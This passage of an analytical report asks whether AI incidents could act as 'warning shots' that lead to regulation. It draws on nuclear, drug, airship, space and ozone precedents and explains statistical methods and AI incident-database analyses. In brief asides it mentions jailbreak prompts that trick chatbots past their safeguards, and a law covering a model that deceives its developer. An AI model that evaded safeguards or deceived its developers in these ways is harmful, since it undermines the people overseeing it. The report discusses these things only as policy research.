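| Visceral | People feel its impact | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
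| Sudden | It happens within a short time | Yes | Doubtful, because people may get used to such attacks |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Yes | Doubtful, because experts have long predicted it |
| Attribution | People blame AI | Very doubtful | Likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely, because governments may want AI for defence |

The pandemic case fails mainly because the pandemic would be hard to attribute to AI and a backlash would be less likely to succeed. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and proving that someone had used a chatbot to design a virus would be even harder. The company might not have kept the conversation, the culprit might have split the work among several accounts, or the model might have run on a private computer. Doctors would also be using AI to find treatments, which would make a campaign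 against AI harder to win. COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet the researchers think governments have done surprisingly little since to prepare for another pandemic.

The researchers compare two attacks on infrastructure that did not involve AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but the petrol shortages and queues drew in the White House. Visible disruption mattered more than technical skill. The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should act now.

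The checklist is useful, but its criteria are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be misleading. Eight criteria with a 70 per cent chance each would give a success rate of about 6 per cent, which makes waiting look hopeless, but several of them tend to occur together. A sudden event is more likely to be visceral, and people can hardly turn against AI unless they already blame it, so attribution and backlash partly measure the same thing. Other criteria conflict, because the more likely an event is, the less it will surprise people. The checklist also judges one type of event at a time, although DeLeo and colleagues found that windows usually open after several. The researchers accept that effective governance may come in many steps, including several warning shots and imperfect policies.

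Their measure of success is also narrow. They require backlash because they want restraints that would reduce the risk of extinction, though they do not say that only a complete halt counts. They treat a response that makes society more resilient as a possible distraction. By that measure, a pandemic that led every country to screen orders for synthetic DNA would have failed as a warning shot, even though it would have changed the rules for AI-assisted biology and possibly saved many lives. If the researchers are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, the narrow measure makes sense for their purpose. But it would miss most of the ways an incident could change the trajectory of AI, including every acceleration.

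### Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

Some writers on AI safety are more hopeful about the effects of incidents. They say that legislators rarely impose costs on an industry because of a hypothetical danger, and that an incident lets them respond to something that has happened. Company leaders sometimes reason in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much stronger regulation may eventually be right, but that it would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write workable rules. If many decision makers think like this, an incident could lead to regulation that years of argument have not produced.

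*Warning shots a theory*, a newsletter post that followed an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that politicians don't need a catastrophe before they act on AI. It says they could wait for most disasters to happen because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI incident could kill them too. Its best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But governments first responded to that knowledge by building the bomb, which weakens the comparison. One reader replied that warnings have to be visceral because most people's beliefs are emotional, but that vivid fictional scenarios could be enough.

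*Will there be warning shots?* accepts that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in many governments were ready beforehand. Those who are hopeful about incidents also want to prepare for them, so the two sides agree more than they seem to. Kingdon's model supports preparing in advance, because a policy window helps only those who already have a proposal.

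The term "warning shot" makes the remaining dispute hard to settle. If people use it only for events that convinced someone, warning shots work by definition, and events that everybody ignored are not counted. Birkland's word "potential" avoids this problem because it also covers events that led to nothing.

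## What did accidents in other technologies change?

Older technologies have also had warning shots, and enough time has passed to see what followed. To judge the effect of one, we need to know the trend before it, what changed afterwards, and what would probably have happened anyway, which is always the least certain.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little dangerous radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear rise in cancer nearby. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for nearly thirty years, which many people blame on the accident.

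But orders had collapsed five years earlier. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 42 reactor orders in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 13 in the next four years combined. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker traces the slump to the oil crisis of 1973, which raised fuel prices, worsened inflation and made borrowing expensive. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Nuclear plants were affected more than coal plants because they cost more to build. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors.

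Koomey and Hultman report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent spare capacity but had 35 per cent in 1975. Interest rates then peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Reactor cancellations are the main evidence on both sides of the debate over whether the Three Mile Island accident changed the course of nuclear power. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. By the Energy Information Administration's figures, utilities cancelled 46 reactors in the five years from 1974 to 1978 and 54 in the five years from 1980 to 1984. The later cancellations came from a smaller stock of unfinished orders, so the rate rose. According to Poberejsky and Gex (2024),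 in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, 32 of the later cancellations were of reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident. New safety rules could explain that, but so could interest rates at the time.

Poberejsky and Gex conclude that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident. They compared the country with a synthetic control, a combination of other countries that stands in for a United States where the accident never happened.

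That estimate seems far too high. At the end of 1978, 125 ordered reactors still had no full operating licence. Utilities finished 51 of these, so completing the rest would have added 74. The remaining 126 would have required new orders, which would have taken almost forty years to place at the pace of 1975 to 1978. The method may also have missed the slump in orders, because construction lags behind them. Regulators issued 28 construction permits in 1977 and 1978, when utilities ordered only six reactors, so the American industry still looked healthy in construction data just before the accident.

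New orders for nuclear plants would probably have been rare throughout the 1980s even without the Three Mile Island accident. The accident may have caused some half-built plants to be cancelled. It may also have made a later revival harder, but nobody has measured that effect well.

The accident's effect on safety practice is much clearer. Walker writes that the industry and its regulator had come to regard a major accident as almost inconceivable. Afterwards they reformed operator training, control-room instruments and emergency planning, and utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Public opinion also shifted. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, a poll just before the accident found 53 per cent in favour of more plants and 29 per cent against, and opponents became a majority just after it.

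The accident also led to a 1980 referendum in Sweden, in which voters chose among plans for phasing out nuclear power. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held the vote without Three Mile Island. After the vote, parliament set 2010 as the end date, but the government let utilities start up new reactors in the meantime, and about two-thirds of the country's plants were still running in 2010.

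### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded during a safety test at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials did not announce the accident until 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. No general treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours about such an accident. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for civil nuclear power, adopted two binding conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of accidents and the other covering emergency assistance.

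The agency could move this fast partly because its experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. States had shown little interest in making the guidelines binding, and without Chernobyl they would probably have left them voluntary for years.

Chernobyl's effect on reactor building is harder to establish. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after the accident. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors per country per year, depending on the statistical controls. In the other 19, it fell by at most 0.3.

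Fossil fuel interests in democracies may have taken advantage of public fear after Chernobyl. In the US Congress, members who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to make more speeches against it. If this is right, the accident mattered partly because well-funded opponents were ready to use it.

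However, the number of operating reactors is slow to reflect a change of mind, because a reactor that opens in 1987 may have been ordered in 1973. Makarin and colleagues write that American reactor numbers kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising after Chernobyl. But the Energy Information Administration's table shows 101 operable reactors at the end of 1986 and 112 in 1990. The total stopped rising when utilities had finished nearly all the reactors they were going to finish. They had ordered none since 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so that accident cannot explain why orders stopped.

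Chernobyl's effect is also hard to isolate because every country learned of the accident at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 too, which made fossil fuels more attractive. France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants and had little need for more.

Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013) uses a better measure, the capacity of reactors on which construction began each year. She studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl (1986) reduced construction worldwide, while Three Mile Island (1979) did not. In the United States alone, construction fell sharply after Three Mile Island but not after Chernobyl. Her American estimate treats every year from 1979 to 2009 as affected by Three Mile Island, so it also includes the effects of anything else that discouraged construction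 in that period.

Reactor construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977, so Chernobyl probably deepened and prolonged an existing decline. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as just one factor. The effect varied a lot by country. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed all its plants, while Finland halted its plans but began building a new reactor in 2005. Csereklyei found that the effect wore off after ten to thirty years in some regions.

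The choice of counterfactual greatly affects estimates of an accident's harm. Makarin and colleagues estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life because the missing reactors led countries to burn more fossil fuel, which made the air dirtier. They warn against taking the number literally, and it would be smaller if many of those reactors would never have been built anyway.

### Fukushima

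In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its cooling, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated seven, the highest level on the international scale of nuclear events. But by Csereklyei's figures, Fukushima released less than a third as much radioactive material as Chernobyl and badly contaminated about 600 square kilometres, compared with 13,000.

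The international response was weaker. In September 2011, IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan covering 12 areas, including emergency preparedness and the training of regulators. Switzerland wanted to go further and proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, to make the latest standards the benchmark for old plants as well as new ones. *Ten years on from Fukushima* (2021), by the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, reports that the proposal won the two-thirds majority needed to call a diplomatic conference.

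The amendment failed at the 2015 conference. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Upgrading old reactors is expensive, and the countries with the most reactors would have paid the most. In World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, the head of the Swiss regulator says domestic reasons would have kept too many countries from ratifying the amendment.

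The treaties that followed Chernobyl probably also made a new one seem less urgent after Fukushima. In 1986 the law had an obvious gap, since no state had to warn the others of a nuclear accident. By 2011 the conventions had filled that gap, and the remaining dispute was about how much safety to pay for.

Germany reacted more strongly than almost any country outside Japan. A centre-left government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami it suspended the extension, and within months it committed to closing every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis.

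Fukushima brought Germany's nuclear exit forward by roughly a decade compared with the plan in force the day before the accident, but it hardly changed the date compared with the plan of 2000. The first comparison is the right counterfactual, because a world without the tsunami would have started with the extension of reactor lifetimes in place. The Social Democrats and Greens opposed the extension, and the Greens' win in a state election two weeks after the accident gave Merkel her own reasons to hurry. Part of the extension might have been reversed even without the accident, because the Social Democrats joined her government in 2013.

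### Thalidomide

From the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide for nausea. It caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies. Hardly any were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill before Congress. He had been investigating drug companies since 1959 and mainly wanted lower prices. His bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs worked. The law then required evidence only of safety. In June 1962 a Senate committee removed most of the provisions he cared about.

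In July the *Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. By October Congress had unanimously passed a stronger bill that dropped Kefauver's patent clauses. Companies now had to prove effectiveness through controlled trials, get consent from patients in tests, and wait for approval before selling a drug. Under the old law, they could start selling after a fixed period if the agency had not objected.

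Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Congress adopted the requirement because it was in the bill that happened to be available. The consent rule is more closely connected to the scandal, since the manufacturer had sent tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for loosely supervised "trials", and many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

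Without the thalidomide scandal, Congress would probably have passed something like the committee's weak bill in 1962, and the requirement to prove effectiveness might have taken many more years. West Germany had several thousand victims, but its parliament did not pass a comparable law until 1976. So the number of victims was a poor guide to how quickly a country acted, and having a bill ready mattered much more.

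The law may also have slowed the industry. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that it had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half. Critics replied that the number had started falling before 1962 and had also fallen in Britain, which had no such law at first. As with Three Mile Island, the size of the effect depends on how much of the earlier decline would have continued anyway.

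### The Hindenburg

On 6 May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. People often say the disaster ended passenger airship travel.

The airship business was still active when the Hindenburg burned. The ship had made ten round trips to the United States in 1936, and its owners were building a sister ship. But Britain had given up on large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the US Navy had lost three of its own. Aeroplanes were also catching up quickly. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939. The Atlantic flight took about a day, while the Hindenburg had needed two or three.

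The Second World War began 28 months after the Hindenburg fire and would have stopped German flights to America in any case, so the fire prevented at most about two years of airship travel on a few routes. After the war, airships would have had to compete with much faster aeroplanes. Without the fire, airship travel might have ended less suddenly, but it is hard to see how it could have competed successfully.

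### Sputnik

Sputnik, a small Soviet satellite launched on 4 October 1957, harmed nobody, but it frightened the American government into developing technology faster because the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to America.

American spending on science was modest before Sputnik. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a national science foundation with a first budget of 33.5 million dollars, but when Congress created one, it received only 3.5 million for its first full year. By 1959 its budget was more than three times what it had been before Sputnik. In 1958 Congress also created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal money for education had repeatedly failed before then, and the word "defense" in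 the act's title helped them.

The United States was not far behind the Soviet Union in rocketry. It had announced plans for a satellite in 1955 and launched one in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. If the Americans had gone first, the panic would probably have been milder, but the Soviet Union was likely to cause another one. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later John F. Kennedy proposed landing an astronaut on the Moon. So without Sputnik, the space race would have had another trigger within four years. It is less certain that a later shock would have led to the education act, because the act's supporters needed the shock to come while they had the votes.

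### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but industry resisted wider controls for years. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation and research but did not limit any gas.

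Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about a third or more each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, and countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances from 1990 levels.

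By then, the UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years, and governments had agreed in Vienna to continue working towards a protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and thought it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation made them profitable. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the parties had deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it.

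A protocol was therefore likely even without the ozone hole, though it would probably have been later or weaker. Benedick's account may understate the hole's influence, since delegates who agreed not to discuss it could still have worried about it. The hole probably mattered more when the protocol was tightened after 1987, because by then measurements had shown that CFCs were the cause.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

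Work on AI governance has used cases like these to identify five conditions under which a shock tends to produce an international agreement. An institution with technical expertise and the standing to call governments together must already exist. People must be able to tell what caused the harm, the harm must cross borders, the main governments' interests must align, and a workable solution must be available. The table shows whether each condition held in five of the cases.

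| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after the protocol | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Political alignment | Untested | Yes | No | Yes | Untested |
| Available solution | National reforms | Yes | Yes, but costly | Nearly | Yes |
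| Binding agreement | None | Two in five months | None | Within about two years | None |

The list fits the nuclear cases well. Chernobyl met every condition, and Fukushima did not meet the two that mattered most to the governments involved. The ozone hole fits less well, because governments signed an agreement before anyone had proved its cause. A theory that predicted damage from CFCs was apparently enough. COVID-19 also fits less well, because its origin is still in dispute, yet members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States and after more than three years of negotiation. Unclear attribution may slow an agreement without preventing it.

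Thalidomide shows a gap in the list. It harmed children in dozens of countries, the cause was clear by 1962, and the remedy was well understood, yet no treaty followed. Each government could protect its own people by changing its own law. By contrast, no country can keep out fallout from a neighbour's reactor, or repair the ozone layer while others go on releasing CFCs. The third condition should therefore cover whether a country can stop the harm by itself. A single country can stop some AI harms, for example by banning a faulty medical product, but it would have more difficulty stopping an AI agent that attacks its computers from abroad.

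The evidence for the conditions is thin. They rest mainly on four cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. By Fearon's formula, four cases and five explanatory conditions leave minus two degrees of freedom, so many other lists would fit equally well. Political alignment is also easy to see in retrospect, because an agreement is the best evidence that governments' interests were aligned. In 1985 few people would have thought the Soviet Union was ready to sign a treaty on reporting its own accidents. The conditions are more useful for preparing than for predicting, since governments can build institutions and draft solutions in advance.

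### Accidents that few people remember

All these events are famous, and events that changed something are more likely to become famous. This is the selection bias Capoccia and Kelemen warned about. The remedy is to look for similar events that attracted little attention.

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had almost the same cause as an earlier one at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and someone noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, so nothing melted. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear industry learned almost nothing from the first accident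 until the second did visible damage.

Thalidomide also has a comparison case. In April 1962 the American company that had wanted to sell thalidomide withdrew MER/29, a cholesterol drug that had given hundreds of patients cataracts. The company had sold it using falsified safety data. MER/29 harmed far more Americans than thalidomide did, but two months later the Senate committee still weakened Kefauver's drug bill. Thalidomide had more effect on the law because its victims were babies and its story had a heroine, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve it.

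The obvious comparison for the Hindenburg is the USS Akron, an American naval airship that crashed at sea in 1933. The crash killed 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg, but no camera recorded it. Similarly, the public took little notice when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, although the missile mattered more for American security than Sputnik did. In these pairs, what people could see or picture mattered more than the size of the harm or threat.

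A disaster can also be famous without having changed much, as the Hindenburg was, so neither fame nor obscurity reliably shows how much an accident changed. People also forget successes. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima and met similar waves, but it stood on higher ground behind a taller wall. According to Poberejsky and Gex, people used it as a refuge after the tsunami. Estimates of how tsunamis affect nuclear power should include Onagawa as well as Fukushima.

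Csereklyei's history lists ten accidents at reactors and other nuclear sites up to 2011 that were rated five or more for severity, or would have been if anyone had rated them. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are well known for changing policy in many countries. So roughly 30 per cent of the accidents on her list had wide political effects, compared with all three of the famous ones.

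Even 30 per cent needs adjusting. The Soviet Union hid three of the ten accidents, including a waste explosion at Kyshtym in 1957 that rates a six, so the public could not react to them. Leaving those out raises the figure to three in seven, or about 43 per cent. The list is incomplete, however, and adding the missing accidents would lower the figure again. At least one of the remaining four accidents also had an effect, since the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale reactor led to a national inspectorate. The partial meltdown of a small Swiss reactor at Lucens in 1969 had no detectable effect on construction worldwide. With 43 per cent in place of 100, the replacement formula gives a wait more than twice as long for the next accident with a similar effect.

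## How can the size of the effect be estimated?

Waiting times indicate how soon a similar event might have happened, but not how much the original event changed. To estimate that, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the incident. Comparing American reactor orders in the six years up to 1978 with the six years after would attribute 83 missing orders to Three Mile Island. Assuming instead that orders would have continued at the slow pace of 1975 to 1978 gives only about 20.

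### Three statistical designs

In an **interrupted time series**, researchers fit a trend to the years before an event, extend it, and compare the extension with what happened. The usual model is

Y = a + bt + cD + dD(t − T)

where Y is the outcome at time t, T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, and b is the slope before the event. The event's effect is a sudden jump, c, plus a change of slope, d. If Y is the number of models a company has released, a single delayed release would show up in c and a lasting slowdown in d.

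The design needs enough earlier observations to establish the trend, an unexpected event, and nothing else important happening at the same time. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) gives a simple AI example. An OpenAI update to ChatGPT in June 2023 made "jailbreak" prompts, which trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, harder to use. The paper projects the earlier growth in such prompts forward and finds that the actual number fell instead. The data began only in December 2022, though, so the projection is based on about six months of history. Jailbreaking was a new hobby that might have stopped growing without the update, and some users may have moved to unmonitored forums.

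**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group. Suppose a state passes a law on cloned voices, and reported voice frauds fall from 200 to 150 a year. In a neighbouring state without the law, they fall from 180 to 170. The estimated effect of the law is (150 − 200) − (170 − 180), or 40 fewer frauds a year. The estimate is right only if the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law, and if the law did not affect the neighbouring state. If voice companies respond to the law by building consent checks into every copy they sell, fraud falls in the neighbouring state too, and the estimate is too small.

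**Synthetic control** helps when no single neighbour is a good match. Researchers build a comparison from several untouched places, choosing the weights so that the combination follows the affected place as closely as possible before the event. If place 1 is the affected one, the effect at time t is

Y₁(t) − [w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)]

where none of the weights w is negative and they add up to 1. Suppose the best match for a state is 60 per cent of one neighbour and 40 per cent of another, which later record 50 and 30 frauds a month. The synthetic state has 42. If the real state has 35, the law prevented an estimated seven frauds a month. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method to study terrorism in the Basque Country. They compared it with a mixture of Catalonia and Madrid, and found that the conflict had lowered output per person by about 10 per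 cent.

To check such a result, researchers repeat the calculation for each untouched place as if the event had happened there. With 19 comparison places, the strongest possible result is that the real effect is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The method also fails if the outcome responds slowly, as happened when researchers applied it to reactor construction after Three Mile Island.

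### Why AI development has no comparison group

All three designs are easiest to trust when an event affects one place but not similar ones. AI development as a whole has no unaffected group to compare against. The few companies that build the most capable systems hire one another's staff, depend on the same suppliers and compete for the same customers, and news of the 2026 breaches reached all of them.

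Comparing the companies with one another can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose an incident leads one company to cut its training by 20 per cent, and its frightened rivals cut theirs by 15 per cent. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of 5 points, although the whole field slowed sharply. If instead the company had two rivals of the same size, and each expanded its training by 10 per cent to win the company's customers, the estimate would be 30 points, although the field as a whole did not slow. The method subtracts any change shared by all the companies, which is often the change that matters most for the trajectory of AI.

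Other technologies cannot serve as a comparison for AI either, even when industries such as biotechnology, ordinary software and solar power are combined into a synthetic AI industry. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest member, and no other industry has recently matched AI's growth in investment.

Narrower questions are easier to answer because researchers can compare a country that passed a law with neighbours that did not, or hospitals that used a faulty model with hospitals that used another. But even a complete set of such comparisons would miss any effect that reached every country or hospital.

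### Tracking AI incidents like a disease

Public health officials are used to working with late and incomplete case reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies public health methods to the AI Incident Database. It aims to sort each kind of harm into a phase, such as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic, and tests whether particular events changed the number of incidents.

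For self-driving cars, the analysis used 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 and 17 selected events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three product launches. For each event, it compared the average monthly level of incidents in the six months before and after, measured in standard deviations.

If none of the 17 events had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 per cent. Abraham and colleagues therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. In the most common version, if only one of the 17 results is strong, it needs a p-value below about 0.003 to pass, instead of 0.05.

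None of the 17 effects remained statistically significant after the correction. The researchers' predictions about the direction of the effects were not much better than guesswork. Three of the nine events they expected to raise the number of incidents did so, and three of the eight they expected to lower it did.

This does not show that the events had no effect, because the database has too few self-driving incidents to tell. It has about 0.6 a month, or nearly four in half a year. Even if an event stopped every incident, there would be only about four in the half-year before it and none in the half-year after. If each incident was equally likely to fall on either side, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. Passing the 0.003 threshold would take about ten incidents before the event and none after it.

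The best-known of the 17 events is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Over the next six months, incidents fell by 0.68 standard deviations, or three to four incidents. The explanation is that Uber suspended its tests within nine days, so this period also includes the response to the crash. Abraham and colleagues list the death and the suspension as separate events, but both happened in the same month and have the same score, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

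According to Abraham and colleagues, several states also tightened their testing requirements, and the whole sector tested less on public roads. Less testing would mean fewer incidents even if no car became safer. Incidents returned to their usual level within a year, which fits a temporary slowdown better than a permanent change. However, incident counts cannot show whether the states kept their stricter requirements.

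### Deepfakes

The same researchers studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices) between March 2017 and September 2025. They compared the three months before each of 22 policy events with the three months after, and this time a minority of the effects remained significant after the correction. The clearest improvement followed a change to TikTok's rules in August 2020, after which the adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations. The risk rose by almost as much around the start of a Facebook competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. The Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety in 2023, and the EU's AI Act had no significant effect.

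Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules work when they reach a platform that can enforce them. That is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak support for it. Around 2020 the database recorded one deepfake incident every three to five months, so one or two cases could decide a comparison of two three-month periods. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive.

One study found that deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. It links the rise to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs came out in 2023, so they cannot have caused the 2022 rise. When the researchers allowed the data to split into more periods, the main jump moved to January 2023, which is still before either program was released.

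Laws can also look harmful because governments pass them when a problem is growing. Adjusted risk rose significantly after a group of early bans in 2020 and again after a group of new standards in 2022. Abraham and colleagues attribute both increases to an upward trend that had already begun.

The contrast between the two cases is more convincing than any single test. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, so a regulator knows whom to contact, and a company could lose its permit and its reputation. Thousands of anonymous people had copied the deepfake programs before any government acted, and nobody can recall the copies. A local harm is therefore more likely to change safety practice where a few identifiable organisations control the technology.

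### Why incident counts mislead

Reported incidents can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because journalists write about it more. The first correction is for **exposure**, the amount of use. If cars drive twice as many miles and have the same number of crashes, each mile has become half as dangerous. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024 they drove 23.4 million miles, and the database had 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. The rate is rough because the mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

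Deepfake use has no direct measure comparable to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, giving less weight to older popularity. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data, but the risk adjusted for use was close to its long-term average because the programs had become so popular. Any conclusion about whether deepfakes became more or less dangerous in 2025 depends almost entirely on whether this popularity index is a good measure of use.

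Reporting delay makes counts for the most recent months too low. The average self-driving incident entered the record 170 days after it happened, a delay nearly as long as the six-month windows in the tests. Analysts can correct for this by dividing each recent count by the share of incidents usually reported after that much time. If 20 per cent are reported in the first month, a count of three becomes 15, but a small error in the 20 per cent would change that estimate a lot.

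Media attention is the hardest factor to correct for, because a notable incident attracts it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise stopped its service. After the pause, incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, rose by 0.37 standard deviations. In California's mandatory collision reports, Cruise's crashes fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The correlation between the two records was only 0.12.

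Attention can also generate more attention. In early 2026 the database's blog stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

The OECD's incident monitor, which also draws on the news, shows how hard it is to interpret incident counts over a long period. Cebrian and colleagues report that it recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. They see this as a rapid escalation of risk. Some of the rise surely does reflect greater risk, but ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 also gave newspapers a reason to look for AI in stories where they would once have ignored it. Their simulations also suggest that if regulators always deal with experts' reports first, ordinary users may stop reporting, and later counts will understate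 the problems that users notice.

The definition of an incident also affects the count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents in which harm has happened. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Reports may jump when such a law takes effect, even if nothing else has changed. Counts also treat all incidents alike. The severity scores available to Abraham and colleagues did not help because they measured importance for national security, and neither the Uber death nor a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 had the top score.

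Even a perfect count of incidents would measure harm, which is only indirectly related to AI's trajectory. Release dates, the length of safety tests, spending on computing power, and the dates and contents of laws are better indicators of whether an incident changed that trajectory. There are far fewer of these than incidents, so the best evidence often comes from looking closely at individual decisions.

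### Process tracing

Abraham and colleagues learned more about self-driving cars by reading the reports than by modelling the counts. They could see when Waymo had its first incident in California, when Cruise began to compete with it, and when Cruise left the market. Process tracing is a more formal version of this approach, in which researchers look within one case for evidence that a suspected cause would have left behind.

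Suppose a company slows the training of its next model after an incident. The incident may have been the reason, or the company may have run short of chips or money. Political scientists distinguish four tests by how strongly a piece of evidence separates such explanations. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and the researcher starts out 30 per cent confident that the incident was the cause.

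| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the incident was the cause | Chance if it was not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Managers mention the incident in interviews | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | Those who decided knew of the incident beforehand | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | Minutes show the board cancelling a planned run because of the incident | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
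| Doubly decisive | A full, dated record shows each step from the incident to the decision | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

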